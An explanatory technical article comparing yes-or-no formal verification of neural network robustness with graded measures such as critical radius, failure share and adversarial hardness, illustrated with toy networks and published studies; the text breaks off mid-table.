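# Measuring how robust a neural network is: graded measures, formal verification and sampling

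## What is being asked when a network is checked for robustness?

The robustness of a neural network is the degree to which its answers stay correct when its inputs change slightly. Robustness matters for networks that steer cars and aircraft or read medical images. Dirt on a lens, noise in a sensor or deliberate manipulation can all disturb an input a little, and none of them should change the answer. Formal verification, which computer scientists first developed for hardware and ordinary software, tries to prove mathematically that no disturbance up to a given size changes the answer. Testing means running the network on many disturbed inputs and checking the results. Downing and Bultan (2023), in *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, argued that proofs are hard to obtain for networks of realistic size, while random tests work at almost any size but cannot distinguish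 a network with no failures from one with very few. They also argued that a yes-or-no verdict is often not enough, and that engineers need a measure of how robust a network is.

### Classifiers, scores and margins

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Each input is a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, represent a grey-scale image by one number per pixel, between 0 and 1, and a colour image by three numbers per pixel. MNIST is a standard collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, so a classifier for MNIST takes in 784 numbers and outputs ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. Below, x stands for an input and f(x) for the class that the network assigns to it.

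Between the input and the scores lie layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer, in the account of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without a step like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. With ReLUs, the network behaves like one weighted sum until the input to some ReLU crosses zero, and then like a different one.

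The network's answer depends only on how the scores compare, so it is convenient to use the margin m(x), the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the digit is a 3, and the network gives 4.1 to "3", 3.6 to "8" and less to everything else, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means a correct answer. A margin of zero is a tie, which the usual convention counts as a failure.

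### How small is a small change?

Carlini and Wagner list three distances that researchers commonly use to compare an image with its changed version. Two of them matter here. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance,

L2 = √((x1′ − x1)² + … + (xn′ − xn)²)

and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number,

L∞ = max(|x1′ − x1|, …, |xn′ − xn|).

The choice of distance can change which of two changes to an image counts as smaller. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both measures, so it is the larger change under L∞ but the smaller one under L2. Carlini and Wagner hold that no distance matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to name a best one.

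The perturbation region is the set of changed inputs being considered, usually all points within a radius ε of the original input. It is a ball under the L2 distance and a box under the L∞ distance, because L∞ lets each input number change by up to ε independently of the others. Downing and Bultan allow a separate limit for each number, which gives a box with unequal sides. An adversarial example is a point in the perturbation region for which the network gives a different answer than it gives for the original input.

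Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made image classifiers fail on every image they tried, using changes that a person hardly notices. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a well-known demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that time, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For each number in a photograph, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error. They then changed the network's classification by moving every number in the harmful direction by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

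Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes suffice because their effects add up across the inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size w. If every input with a positive weight rises by ε and every input with a negative weight falls by ε, the sum grows by εwn, in proportion to the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, w = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the sum rises by 3.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size and a coin toss decides whether each input rises or falls, the sum typically changes by only εw√n, which is 0.14 here.

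Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST. For each network, they computed tailored changes to the images, with a typical size per pixel of 0.058 for one network and 0.065 for the other. These changes made both networks misclassify every training image. Random noise with a larger typical size, 0.1, caused no errors in either network.

Untrained networks can also have adversarial examples, so faulty training is not the whole explanation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) examines convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, with random weights. It proves that, under mild conditions on the input, such a network very probably has an adversarial example at an L2 distance on the order of the input's length divided by √n, and that a single step along the gradient (the direction in which the score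 changes fastest) reaches it. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth relative of the ReLU, but Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that it also holds for the ReLU.

### The yes-or-no question and its possible answers

Binary verification is the task of deciding whether a perturbation region contains any adversarial example. As a formula, robustness at x with radius ε means:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x)

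Here ‖x′ − x‖ is whichever distance the analyst has chosen. The formula covers one network, one input and one radius, so a result for one image doesn't guarantee the same result for another. It can also hold when f(x) is wrong, so researchers usually start from an input that the network classifies correctly. For such an input, the formula means that the margin stays above zero throughout the region, which is how *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) writes it.

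There are too many points to check one by one. If each pixel of an MNIST image may only keep its value or move one step up or down, there are already 3^784 possible images, a number with 375 digits. A verifier, a program that tries to determine whether the formula holds, therefore has to reason about the region as a whole.

Such a program can end in three ways. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof of robustness, −1 for an adversarial example and 0 for an inconclusive run. Two properties determine how much these outcomes are worth:

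- A verifier is **sound** if, whenever it returns "robust", no adversarial example exists in the region.
- A verifier is **complete** if, given enough time, it settles every case and never ends with "unknown".

Neither property implies the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, because it never falsely claims robustness, but it is useless. A program that always returns "robust" is never inconclusive, but its answers are unreliable. Usage varies slightly. Liu and colleagues make it part of completeness that every reported violation is real, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) makes it part of soundness.

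Incomplete verifiers are used because exact verification can take too long. Exact verification is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow, and according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), difficult cases often can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation. An incomplete verifier saves time by approximating. It computes a set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce in the region, and probably some outputs that the network cannot produce. If this set contains only correct answers, the network is proven robust in that region. If it also contains wrong answers, the result is inconclusive, because those answers may come from the approximation alone.

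Researchers in this field take false claims seriously, as the scoring of their annual competition shows. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong result. When two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply the input that caused it. The organisers checked the violation by running the network on that input, whereas no check of a robustness claim takes so little computation.

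### Why an attack can refute robustness but not prove it

An attack searches for an adversarial example, usually guided by the gradient. A single point with the wrong answer makes the formula false, but a failed search doesn't prove it true, because another search may find such a point. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, describe what attacks and proofs establish in terms of the critical radius, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. Successful attacks give upper bounds on this radius, and sound proofs give lower bounds. If an attack succeeds at distance 0.3 and a proof establishes robustness within radius 0.1, the critical radius is between 0.1 and 0.3.

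Researchers learned early on that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Defensive distillation, a method of retraining networks to withstand attacks, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on networks with this defence. The earlier success rate had been low mainly because the attacks were too weak.

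Even stronger attacks can miss wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and correct answers around them. They then attacked each network with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with a standard set of other attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the planted points. In two of the networks, the average L∞ distances from the planted points to the nearest correct answer were 0.00026 and 0.00073, in regions with radii of 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. A long and competent search can therefore find no wrong answers in a region that is not robust. Because the team built these networks to hide their failures, the result doesn't indicate how common such small areas of wrong answers are in ordinary networks. The planted points also exposed false proofs by three well-known verifiers, so even a sound method depends on correct code.

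### Three networks small enough to work out by hand

Real networks are too large to work through on paper, so three tiny ones will serve as test cases. Each takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and chooses between two classes. The original input is (0, 0), distance is measured in the L∞ norm, and the answer is correct when the margin m is above 0.

| Network | Margin m | m at (0, 0) | An adversarial example | m at that point |
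|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) | 1.5 | (1, 0) | −0.5 |
| B | 1.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) | 1.5 | (1, 1) | −0.5 |
| C | 0.8 − ReLU(x1) | 0.8 | (1, 0) | −0.2 |

In network A, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both equal 1 at the point (1, 0), so both ReLUs output 1 and the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Network B lacks the second ReLU and classifies (1, 0) correctly, with a margin of 0.5, but at (1, 1) x1 + x2 is 2 and the margin falls to −0.5. Network C does not use x2, and its margin at (1, 0) is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

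For radius 1, the perturbation region is the square in which x1 and x2 each run from −1 to 1. All three adversarial examples lie in it, on its edge or at a corner, so a complete verifier would return "not robust" for A, B and C. The point (1, 1) is at L∞ distance 1 from the origin but at L2 distance 1.41, so it would fall outside an L2 region of the same radius.

There are three ways to check the robustness of a network that nobody can analyse by hand. An attack searches the region for an adversarial example, so it can disprove robustness but never prove it. A sound verifier covers every point in the region at once and can prove robustness, provided it reaches a verdict. Sampling runs the network on random points from the region and estimates the share of points that fail. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that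 any failure found by sampling is certain, while a run without failures supports only a statistical claim.

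## Why does a yes-or-no answer fail to rank two models?

A complete verifier returns "not robust" for all three tiny networks at radius 1, which doesn't help an engineer choose between them. Downing and Bultan base their argument on this kind of situation. In their example, two networks have the same perturbation region around the same input, but one misclassifies a few points in the region and the other misclassifies many. A binary verifier gives both the same verdict. Counting the misclassified points would distinguish them, and Downing and Bultan regard the network with fewer as more robust.

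Downing and Bultan argue that in many uses no network will ever pass, so engineers cannot break the tie by discarding every network that fails and training until one passes. Heavy rain hides lane markings from human drivers too, so every network that detects lanes will fail in some rain, and it is more useful to ask which network fails least. Similarly, any moving car might cause a crash, so people judge self-driving cars by their crashes per mile and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. Their other example is ChatGPT, which sometimes cites sources that do not exist, and has in this way accused people of crimes they could not have committed. Users already know that it can produce false citations, so they need to know how often it does so and in what circumstances.

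These examples show that engineers need a graded measure, but not that a count of failing points is the right one. Crashes per mile depend on how often each situation comes up on the road, whereas a plain count weights every point in the region equally.

Webb and colleagues had earlier objected that a "no" from binary verification doesn't show how robust the network is, and that a "yes" may be too hard to prove. They consider a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training will almost certainly not make it perfectly robust. Even if it did, the network would probably be too large for anyone to prove that it is robust, and the manufacturer would still have to decide whether the car is safe to sell. They add that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a failure is below an agreed threshold. Mangal (2019), in *Robustness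 of Neural Networks*, likewise calls the usual notions of robustness too strong for practical networks, and asks only that a network be robust with at least a stated probability over the inputs it is likely to meet.

A binary verifier reports the same "no" whether a network violates a property often or very rarely. Webb and colleagues tested 500 properties, each small enough to verify formally, on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network satisfies 328 of them and violates 172. Some of the violations are common enough for plain random sampling to measure their probability in about three minutes. For eight of the other violated properties, 10 billion random inputs did not produce a single violation.

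### The Parkinson's networks

Downing, Eiers and colleagues (2024) compare two real networks in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*. Both detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. These networks, A and B, are unrelated to the tiny networks with the same letters.

Both networks are quantized, which means they round every number to a fixed, coarse grid. Here the inputs run from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/16, so each measurement can take 33 values. The team started from the data of a patient with the disease, let two measurements take any value, and kept the other 20 fixed, which gives a region of 33 × 33 = 1,089 inputs. Their tool, VerQ2, counts the failing inputs by analyzing the network's equations instead of drawing samples. The team then compared the networks over 11 regions. The robust share in the table is the fraction of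 a region's inputs that a network still classifies correctly, or 1 minus the failure share.

| | Parkinson's A | Parkinson's B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | one, with 60 units | two, with 15 units each |
| Ordinary accuracy | 84.21% | 89.47% |
| Failing inputs in the region of 1,089 | 12 (1.1%) | 273 (25.1%) |
| Average robust share over 11 regions | 0.904 | 0.954 |
| Lowest robust share among the 11 | 0.427 | 0.749 |

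A binary verifier would return "not robust" for both networks in the region of 1,089 inputs, although A misclassifies far fewer of them than B. Over the 11 regions, however, B has both the better average and the better minimum. B's minimum of 0.749 equals 1 − 273/1,089, so the 1,089-input region is apparently B's worst. A does even worse in its own worst region, where it misclassifies 57% of the inputs.

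Each model's worst region also accounts for a large part of its average failure share, 54% for A and about half for B. A different choice of 11 regions could therefore change both averages a good deal.

A graded measure thus makes it possible to compare two networks, but it does not determine which summary to use. Downing and colleagues leave that choice to the user, who may prefer the network that is more robust overall or the one that does better on an especially important input. A manufacturer most concerned about the worst-served patient would choose B, while someone who needs a reliable answer for the particular patient in the example would choose A.

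### Failures that nobody can accept

Downing and Bultan accept that a yes-or-no answer suits outcomes that must never occur. Webb and colleagues describe an example from aviation, a network that gives an unmanned aircraft one of five steering instructions to keep it clear of another aircraft. Researchers have written down ten properties for this network, whose violation corresponds to events that cause collisions. A regulator who demands a proof of all ten rejects every network that fails, so doesn't need to rank two failing networks. This rule works only where some network can meet it and a verifier can finish the proof.

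A graded score can even obscure whether a network satisfies such a rule. For one network trained on the Parkinson's data, Downing and colleagues report a region of 3.37 billion inputs with no failures and another of 2.95 billion inputs with 374. The robust shares are 1 and 0.9999999. Random testing of the second region would take about 7.9 million runs, on average, to find a failure. If the property must never fail, only the first region passes, and a binary verifier reports this directly.

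Attackers are another reason to ask whether any failure exists, because an attacker needs only one. Webb and colleagues concede that against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest adversarial example may matter more than how common such examples are, and that their own method can miss failures that occupy a tiny part of the region. But the threat of attack is a stronger reason to measure the critical radius than to give a yes-or-no answer at one fixed ε. Suppose the nearest adversarial examples for two networks lie at distances 0.02 and 0.09. Both networks fail at ε = 0.1, although an attacker can fool the first with a much smaller change. Experiments are needed to show whether a low failure share also makes an attacker's work harder.

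### Repeating the verdict over many inputs

The best reply to Downing and Bultan is that yes-or-no answers can rank two networks when they are counted over many inputs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that designers rarely care about a single region. They verify the regions around all the images in a test set and compare the totals. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within a fixed ε. A network that meets both conditions on 620 of 1,000 images ranks above one that meets them on 540.

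Downing and colleagues write that traditional analysis does not allow comparisons like theirs. This is true for a single region and for the share of each region that fails, but the claim is too strong if applied to ranking networks in general.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen acknowledge that robustness around the test images guarantees nothing about images outside the test set. Verifying many inputs one at a time also takes a long time. Their tool, BaVerLy, verifies similar inputs together in small groups, which is 2.3 times as fast on average. In the best case, it cut the total time from 24 hours to 6. The tests used networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

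Incomplete verifiers are faster, but they can rank models in the wrong order. As *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains, loose bounds cause a verifier to count some robust inputs as non-robust, so the share it certifies is only a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. If one network is robust on 700 of 1,000 images and another on 600, but the verifier certifies 500 for the first and 550 for the second, the less robust network ranks higher. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen prefer complete verification for this reason.

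A complete verifier that runs out of time also leaves some images undecided. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on 1,000 randomly chosen MNIST images. At ε = 0.05, it proved a four-layer network robust on 160 images and ran out of time on 182. It proved a six-layer network robust on 102 images and ran out of time on 231. Among the images with a recorded result, the four-layer network could therefore be robust on anywhere from 160 to 342, and the six-layer network on anywhere from 102 to 333. These ranges overlap, so the verdicts do not establish which network is more robust.

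Robust accuracy also does little to separate models when nearly every image fails. On three CIFAR-10 networks, with ε = 0.03, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 14, 10 and 13 images and found counterexamples for 615, 691 and 925, even though all three networks had undergone training meant to make them robust. The proven totals are so close to zero that even hundreds of verdicts per network barely distinguish the networks. Downing and Bultan's argument is strongest in cases like this, because the failing regions may still differ greatly in how much of each one fails.

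### Repeating the verdict over several radii

An analyst can also keep the input fixed and vary the radius. The analyst runs a complete verifier at the midpoint between the largest radius proven robust and the smallest radius known to fail, and each run halves the range that can contain the critical radius. Downing and Bultan accept this as a kind of graded result but object that it leaves out the density of failures. The nearest failures in their two pictured regions lie at very similar distances, yet one region contains many more failures.

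*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn, combines both forms of repetition. It looks for the critical radius of each input and studies how these radii are distributed, whereas the usual practice is to obtain one verdict per input at a fixed ε. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, significantly improved the distribution in most cases. Repeated yes-or-no verdicts can therefore reveal progress that a single fixed ε might hide. But complete verification again required a lot of computation, which limited the precision of the distributions for some of the networks trained on CIFAR and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

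### When a counterexample is not a mistake

All of these comparisons assume that an adversarial example is an error. For that to hold, Downing (2023) states in *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, the region should contain only changes that make no meaningful difference to the input. A fixed ε does not guarantee this. Afzal and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that α,β-CROWN altered until the network classified it as a 6. The altered digit looks like a 6, and a person might well relabel it too, but it still counts as a violation under the formal definition.

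Afzal and colleagues estimated how often the network's new answer on a counterexample is reasonable. There were thousands of images, too many for people to check, so they used groups of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, and accepted a label as reasonable if about 30% of the group chose it. By this standard, the new answer was reasonable for 190 of 3,320 counterexamples on MNIST (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 on CIFAR-10 (3.4%). The paper reports overall rates of 6.9% and 1.95%, but these match the counts for only one network and radius in each dataset.

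For those two cases the team also checked the images by hand. They judged 79 of the 695 MNIST counterexamples (11.4%, although the paper's text gives 12.86%) and 35 of the 615 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (5.7%) to be reasonable answers. The groups of classifiers had missed more of these cases than they had wrongly accepted.

A "not robust" verdict can be correct even when its counterexample is false, because the same region may also contain a real error. Afzal and colleagues repeated the search on the MNIST network they had checked by hand, with α,β-CROWN set to ignore any answer that the other classifiers accepted for the original image. The number of images proven robust rose only from 294 to 307. The verifier still found counterexamples for 682 images, and a person judged just 22 of these to be reasonable answers. If the classifiers accepted the right labels, at most 35 of the original 695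 "not robust" verdicts (about 5%) were false alarms.

An error of that size could reverse the order of two networks whose scores are close. Counting the failing points does not remove this error, because the count includes every altered 0 that now looks like a 6. The scores are more doubtful for the Parkinson's networks, because two of the voice measurements could take any value in their range. Some of the 273 inputs that network B "misclassified" may be readings for which a doctor would also change the diagnosis.

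## Which graded measures exist, and do they agree?

Most graded measures of robustness give either the distance from an input to the nearest failure or how much of the region around the input fails, and a few combine the two. A network can do well on one measure and badly on another. The three tiny networks are simple enough to show exactly when this happens.

### The distance to the nearest failure

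As a formula, the critical radius of a correctly classified input x is

r*(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ with m(x′) ≤ 0

where m is the margin. Within an L∞ distance r of the origin, neither x1 nor x2 can exceed r. In network B, x1 + x2 therefore reaches at most 2r, and the margin 1.5 − 2r falls to zero at r = 0.75. In network A, the outputs of the two ReLUs add up to (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 when both are active. This is again at most 2r, so A also has a critical radius of 0.75. Network C fails once x1 reaches 0.8. By this measure C is the most robust, and A and B tie.

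Under the L2 distance, B moves from joint last place to first. Its nearest failure is the point (0.75, 0.75), at a distance of 1.06. A and C first fail at (0.75, 0) and (0.8, 0), so their critical radii stay at 0.75 and 0.8.

For real networks, analysts often have to compare certified lower bounds or upper bounds found by attacks instead of the critical radius, and either kind of bound can rank networks in the wrong order. An attack that changed only x1 would find failures of A, B and C at distances 0.75, 1.5 and 0.8, which would make B look almost twice as robust as C in the L∞ distance. Bounds show which of two networks has the larger critical radius only if the lower bound for one exceeds the upper bound for the other.

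Even an exact critical radius doesn't measure how common failures are. It also describes only the largest ball around the input that fits inside the safe region, and Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this ball is a tiny part of the region when the input has many numbers. For example, if the safe region has the volume of a ball 10% wider, the inner ball fills 83% of it for an input of two numbers, but less than one part in 10^32 for an input of 784 pixels. An input near the edge of a large safe region also gets a small critical radius, even if most of its surroundings are safe.

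Huang and colleagues think these limits matter in practice because the perfectly safe balls are so small. They cite a well-trained network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for which more than 90% of the regions with radius 2/255 contained failures. A raindrop on the lens or a change of light can often push an image out of its safe ball, and the critical radius gives no information about how the network behaves outside that ball.

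### The share of the region that fails

The failure share comes in two forms. Downing and Bultan's proposal is to count, which gives

F = (number of failing inputs in the region) / (number of inputs in the region).

This requires a finite number of possible inputs, as in the quantized Parkinson's networks. Webb and colleagues use a probability instead:

F = ∫ 1[m(x′) ≤ 0] p(x′) dx′

The bracketed term equals 1 where the network fails and 0 elsewhere, and p is the probability density of the disturbed inputs. If p is uniform, F is the failing volume divided by the total volume. Many later papers report 1 − F and call it probabilistic robustness.

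At radius 1, the perturbation region of the tiny networks is a square with an area of 4. Network B fails where x1 + x2 is at least 1.5, which is a triangle in one corner with two sides of length 0.5. The triangle's area is 0.125, so B's failure share is 2/64, or 3.1%. Network C fails in a strip 0.2 wide and 2 high, which is 10% of the square. Network A fails in the strip where x1 is at least 0.75 (area 0.5) and in two small triangles next to it (area 0.03125 each). The total area is 0.5625, so A's failure share is 9/64, or 14.1%.

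So A and B tie by distance but differ by a factor of 4.5 in failure share. C ranks as more robust than B by distance but less robust by share. Baluta and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with a drawing of two classifiers. One classifier's failures lie further from the input but fill most of the surrounding ball. They would choose the other classifier for a defence that averages a network's answers over random noise.

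The failure share also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network. One is the radius. For r between 0.8 and 1.5, the shares of B and C are

F_B(r) = (r − 0.75)² / (2r²) and F_C(r) = (r − 0.8) / (2r).

B fails on a larger share than C up to a radius of about 0.804, and C fails on the larger share beyond that. The two measures agree about B and C near the critical radii and disagree only for larger regions.

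The grid matters less here. If both inputs can only take values in steps of 1/16, the square contains 1,089 points. A fails on 185 of them, B on 45 and C on 132. The count ratios, 17.0%, 4.1% and 12.1%, are all higher than the shares by area because grid points on the outer edge of the square count in full, but the order stays the same.

Changing the density alone can reverse the order. Suppose that every disturbance shifts both inputs by the same amount, as a change in brightness does to pixels, and that all shifts between −1 and 1 are equally likely. A and B then fail whenever the shift is 0.75 or more, which happens 12.5% of the time, and C fails 10% of the time, so C now beats B. A failure share is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states the density. Webb and colleagues treat the choice of density as an advantage, since an analyst can use it to give more weight to violations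 that do more damage.

They also write that an integral of exactly zero corresponds to the classical notion of a verified network. This is almost right, because Huang and colleagues prove that if a continuous network gives a wrong answer at one point, it gives wrong answers throughout a neighbourhood of positive volume around that point. Ties are an exception. At a radius of exactly 0.75, the only failing point of network B is the tie at (0.75, 0.75). A single point has no area, so the failure share is 0 although a complete verifier would return "not robust". The density must also be positive wherever failures might lie, or the integral will not count them.

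The failure share does not account for distance, so a failing patch right beside the original input counts the same as an equally large patch at the edge of the region.

### Radii that tolerate a few failures

Baluta and colleagues combine distance and share in a measure called adversarial hardness. It is the largest radius at which the failure share stays within a small threshold θ:

h(θ) = max ε such that F(ε) ≤ θ

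In their experiments θ is 0.1%, and a sampling test called PROVERO decides whether the share at a given radius is low enough.

Huang and colleagues proposed nearly the same idea and called it ε-weakened robustness. A region passes if the network classifies more than 1 − ε of it correctly, and an input's score is the radius of the largest region around it that passes. Their ε is the share of misclassified inputs they tolerate (θ in the formula above), not the radius. They measure this share by counting when the inputs come from a countable set and by volume otherwise.

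Their definition also works with a set of acceptable labels instead of a single correct one. A self-driving car that mistakes a car for a truck can still avoid it, so an analyst may accept every vehicle label and count only other answers as failures. The measure then reflects risk more than accuracy, but someone has to decide which mistakes are harmless.

For network B, h(1%) is 0.874, the radius r at which (r − 0.75)² / (2r²) equals 0.01. The other values in the table follow the same way.

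| Measure | A | B | C | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical radius, L∞ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | C |
| Critical radius, L2 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.80 | B |
| Failure share at radius 1, uniform | 14.1% | 3.1% | 10.0% | B |
| Failure share at radius 1, equal shifts | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% | C |
| Adversarial hardness, θ = 0.1% | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.802 | C |
| Adversarial hardness, θ = 1% | 0.765 | 0.874 | 0.816 | B |

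Adversarial hardness ranks C above B when the threshold θ is below about 0.22%, and B above C otherwise. As θ shrinks towards zero, the hardness approaches the critical radius, so a strict threshold gives the same ranking as distance. A does not rank first on any measure in the table, but it ties with B in two of the six rows.

The definition of hardness has a difficulty that the critical radius does not, because the share of failures can decrease as the region grows. Once a region contains a failure, every larger region contains it too, so an analyst can find the critical radius by repeatedly halving a range. This method is unreliable for hardness. For example, a network with one input that fails only between 0.5 and 0.6 has a failure share of 8.3% at radius 0.6 and 5% at radius 1. With θ = 6%, the network passes up to radius 0.568, fails after that, and passes again from 0.833 onwards.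 A search by halving could end on either side of the range where it fails. Reporting the share at several radii would reveal the problem.

### Adversarial hardness compared with attacks

Baluta and colleagues suggest adversarial hardness as a way to compare two networks without relying on any particular attack. To support this, they tested whether it correlates with the distances at which two attacks succeed, using 33 networks trained on MNIST and five large ones trained on ImageNet. The first attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps along the gradient and returns to the perturbation region whenever a step leaves it. They ran it at 30 radii, measured in L∞, to find the smallest at which it succeeded. The second, Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, looks for the smallest successful change in L2.

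For each network, they computed the Pearson correlation between the hardness and the attack's distance. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (L∞) | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| C&W (L2) | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

The correlations are weaker for the five ImageNet networks, which resemble those in practical use, averaging 0.72 for PGD and 0.65 for C&W. The lowest C&W correlation, 0.39, is for a large MNIST network trained for provable robustness. The paper reports that every correlation is significant at the 1% level. However, with 25 images per network, a correlation must exceed about 0.5 to reach that level in a two-sided test, and three of the C&W correlations do not.

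A bigger problem is that each correlation is computed over 25 images within a single network. It shows that images which are hard to attack also tend to have few failures around them, but not that hardness and attacks rank networks in the same order. Baluta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hardness is useful for comparing two models.

Two measures can correlate perfectly across images within each network and still disagree about which network is more robust. In an invented example, network P has critical radii of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 on three images, and its hardness is always twice the critical radius. Network Q has critical radii of 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18 on the same images, and its hardness is always 1.5 times the critical radius. The correlation within each network is 1, but Q is more robust on every image by critical radius, while P is more robust on every image by hardness (0.10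 against 0.09 on the first). Testing the claim about models would require averaging each measure over each network's images and then correlating the averages across networks.

If a network resisted PGD without being robust, the distance measured for it would also be too large, so a strong correlation with that distance would not be evidence that a measure is reliable.

### From single inputs to a whole model

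All these measures describe one input, so anyone who wants to score a model has to combine them over many. Robust accuracy does this by counting. If r* is set to 0 for inputs that the network gets wrong without any disturbance, then

robust accuracy at ε = share of test inputs with r* > ε.

With the origin as the only test input, all three tiny networks score 100% at a radius of 0.7 and 0% at a radius of 1. At a radius of 0.78, only C scores 100%.

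Bastani and colleagues (2016) split the same information into two numbers in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose critical radius is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average critical radius of those inputs, so a lower severity means worse failures. For the tiny networks at radius 1, the frequency is 100% and the severity equals the critical radius.

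Severity can mislead on its own because the set of inputs it averages over can change. Suppose four images have critical radii of 0.02, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15. At ε = 0.1, the frequency is 75% and the severity is 0.05. If retraining raises the third radius from 0.09 to 0.12, the frequency improves to 50%, but the severity drops to 0.03, which looks worse even though no image became easier to attack.

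Averaging the failure shares over the test inputs gives the probability that a random disturbance of a random test input leads to a wrong answer. An analyst can also count the inputs whose failure share is at most a chosen threshold θ. Setting θ = 0 gives robust accuracy again, apart from ties.

Robust accuracy and average failure share can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 images, model P fails on 0.1% of the region around each of 400 images, and model Q fails on half of the region around each of only 100. Robust accuracy is 60% for P and 90% for Q, but the average failure share is 0.04% for P and 5% for Q. If an image passes when its failure share is at most 1%, P passes on all the images and Q on 90%. Q is the better choice against an attacker who can find any failure that exists, and P is better against random noise.

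When both measures use the same regions, the average failure share cannot exceed 1 minus the robust accuracy, because an input with no failures has a failure share of 0 and any other input has a share of at most 1. A model with a robust accuracy of 90% therefore gives wrong answers to at most 10% of random disturbances. A low average failure share does not guarantee a high robust accuracy, as model P shows.

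### How critical radii are distributed

Bosman and colleagues propose distributions of critical radii. Readers can take the robust accuracy at any ε from the distribution's curve, so nobody has to choose an acceptable ε in advance.

Their main experiment used 12 MNIST networks often used in other verification studies, none of them trained adversarially. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and kept those the network classified correctly, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. For each pair, they searched a list of 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399, for the largest that a complete verifier could prove safe. Each run had a time limit of one hour.

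Checking two radii at once cut the average time per training image from 2.7 hours to 1.9. A proof of robustness at the larger radius also covers the smaller one, and a counterexample at the smaller radius also applies at the larger one. In 61 of the 2,301 cases, the critical radius remained somewhat uncertain because runs hit the time or memory limits.

The ranking turned out to depend on ε. The percentages below refer to training images that each network classified correctly.

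| Network | Robust at ε = 0.012 | Robust at ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

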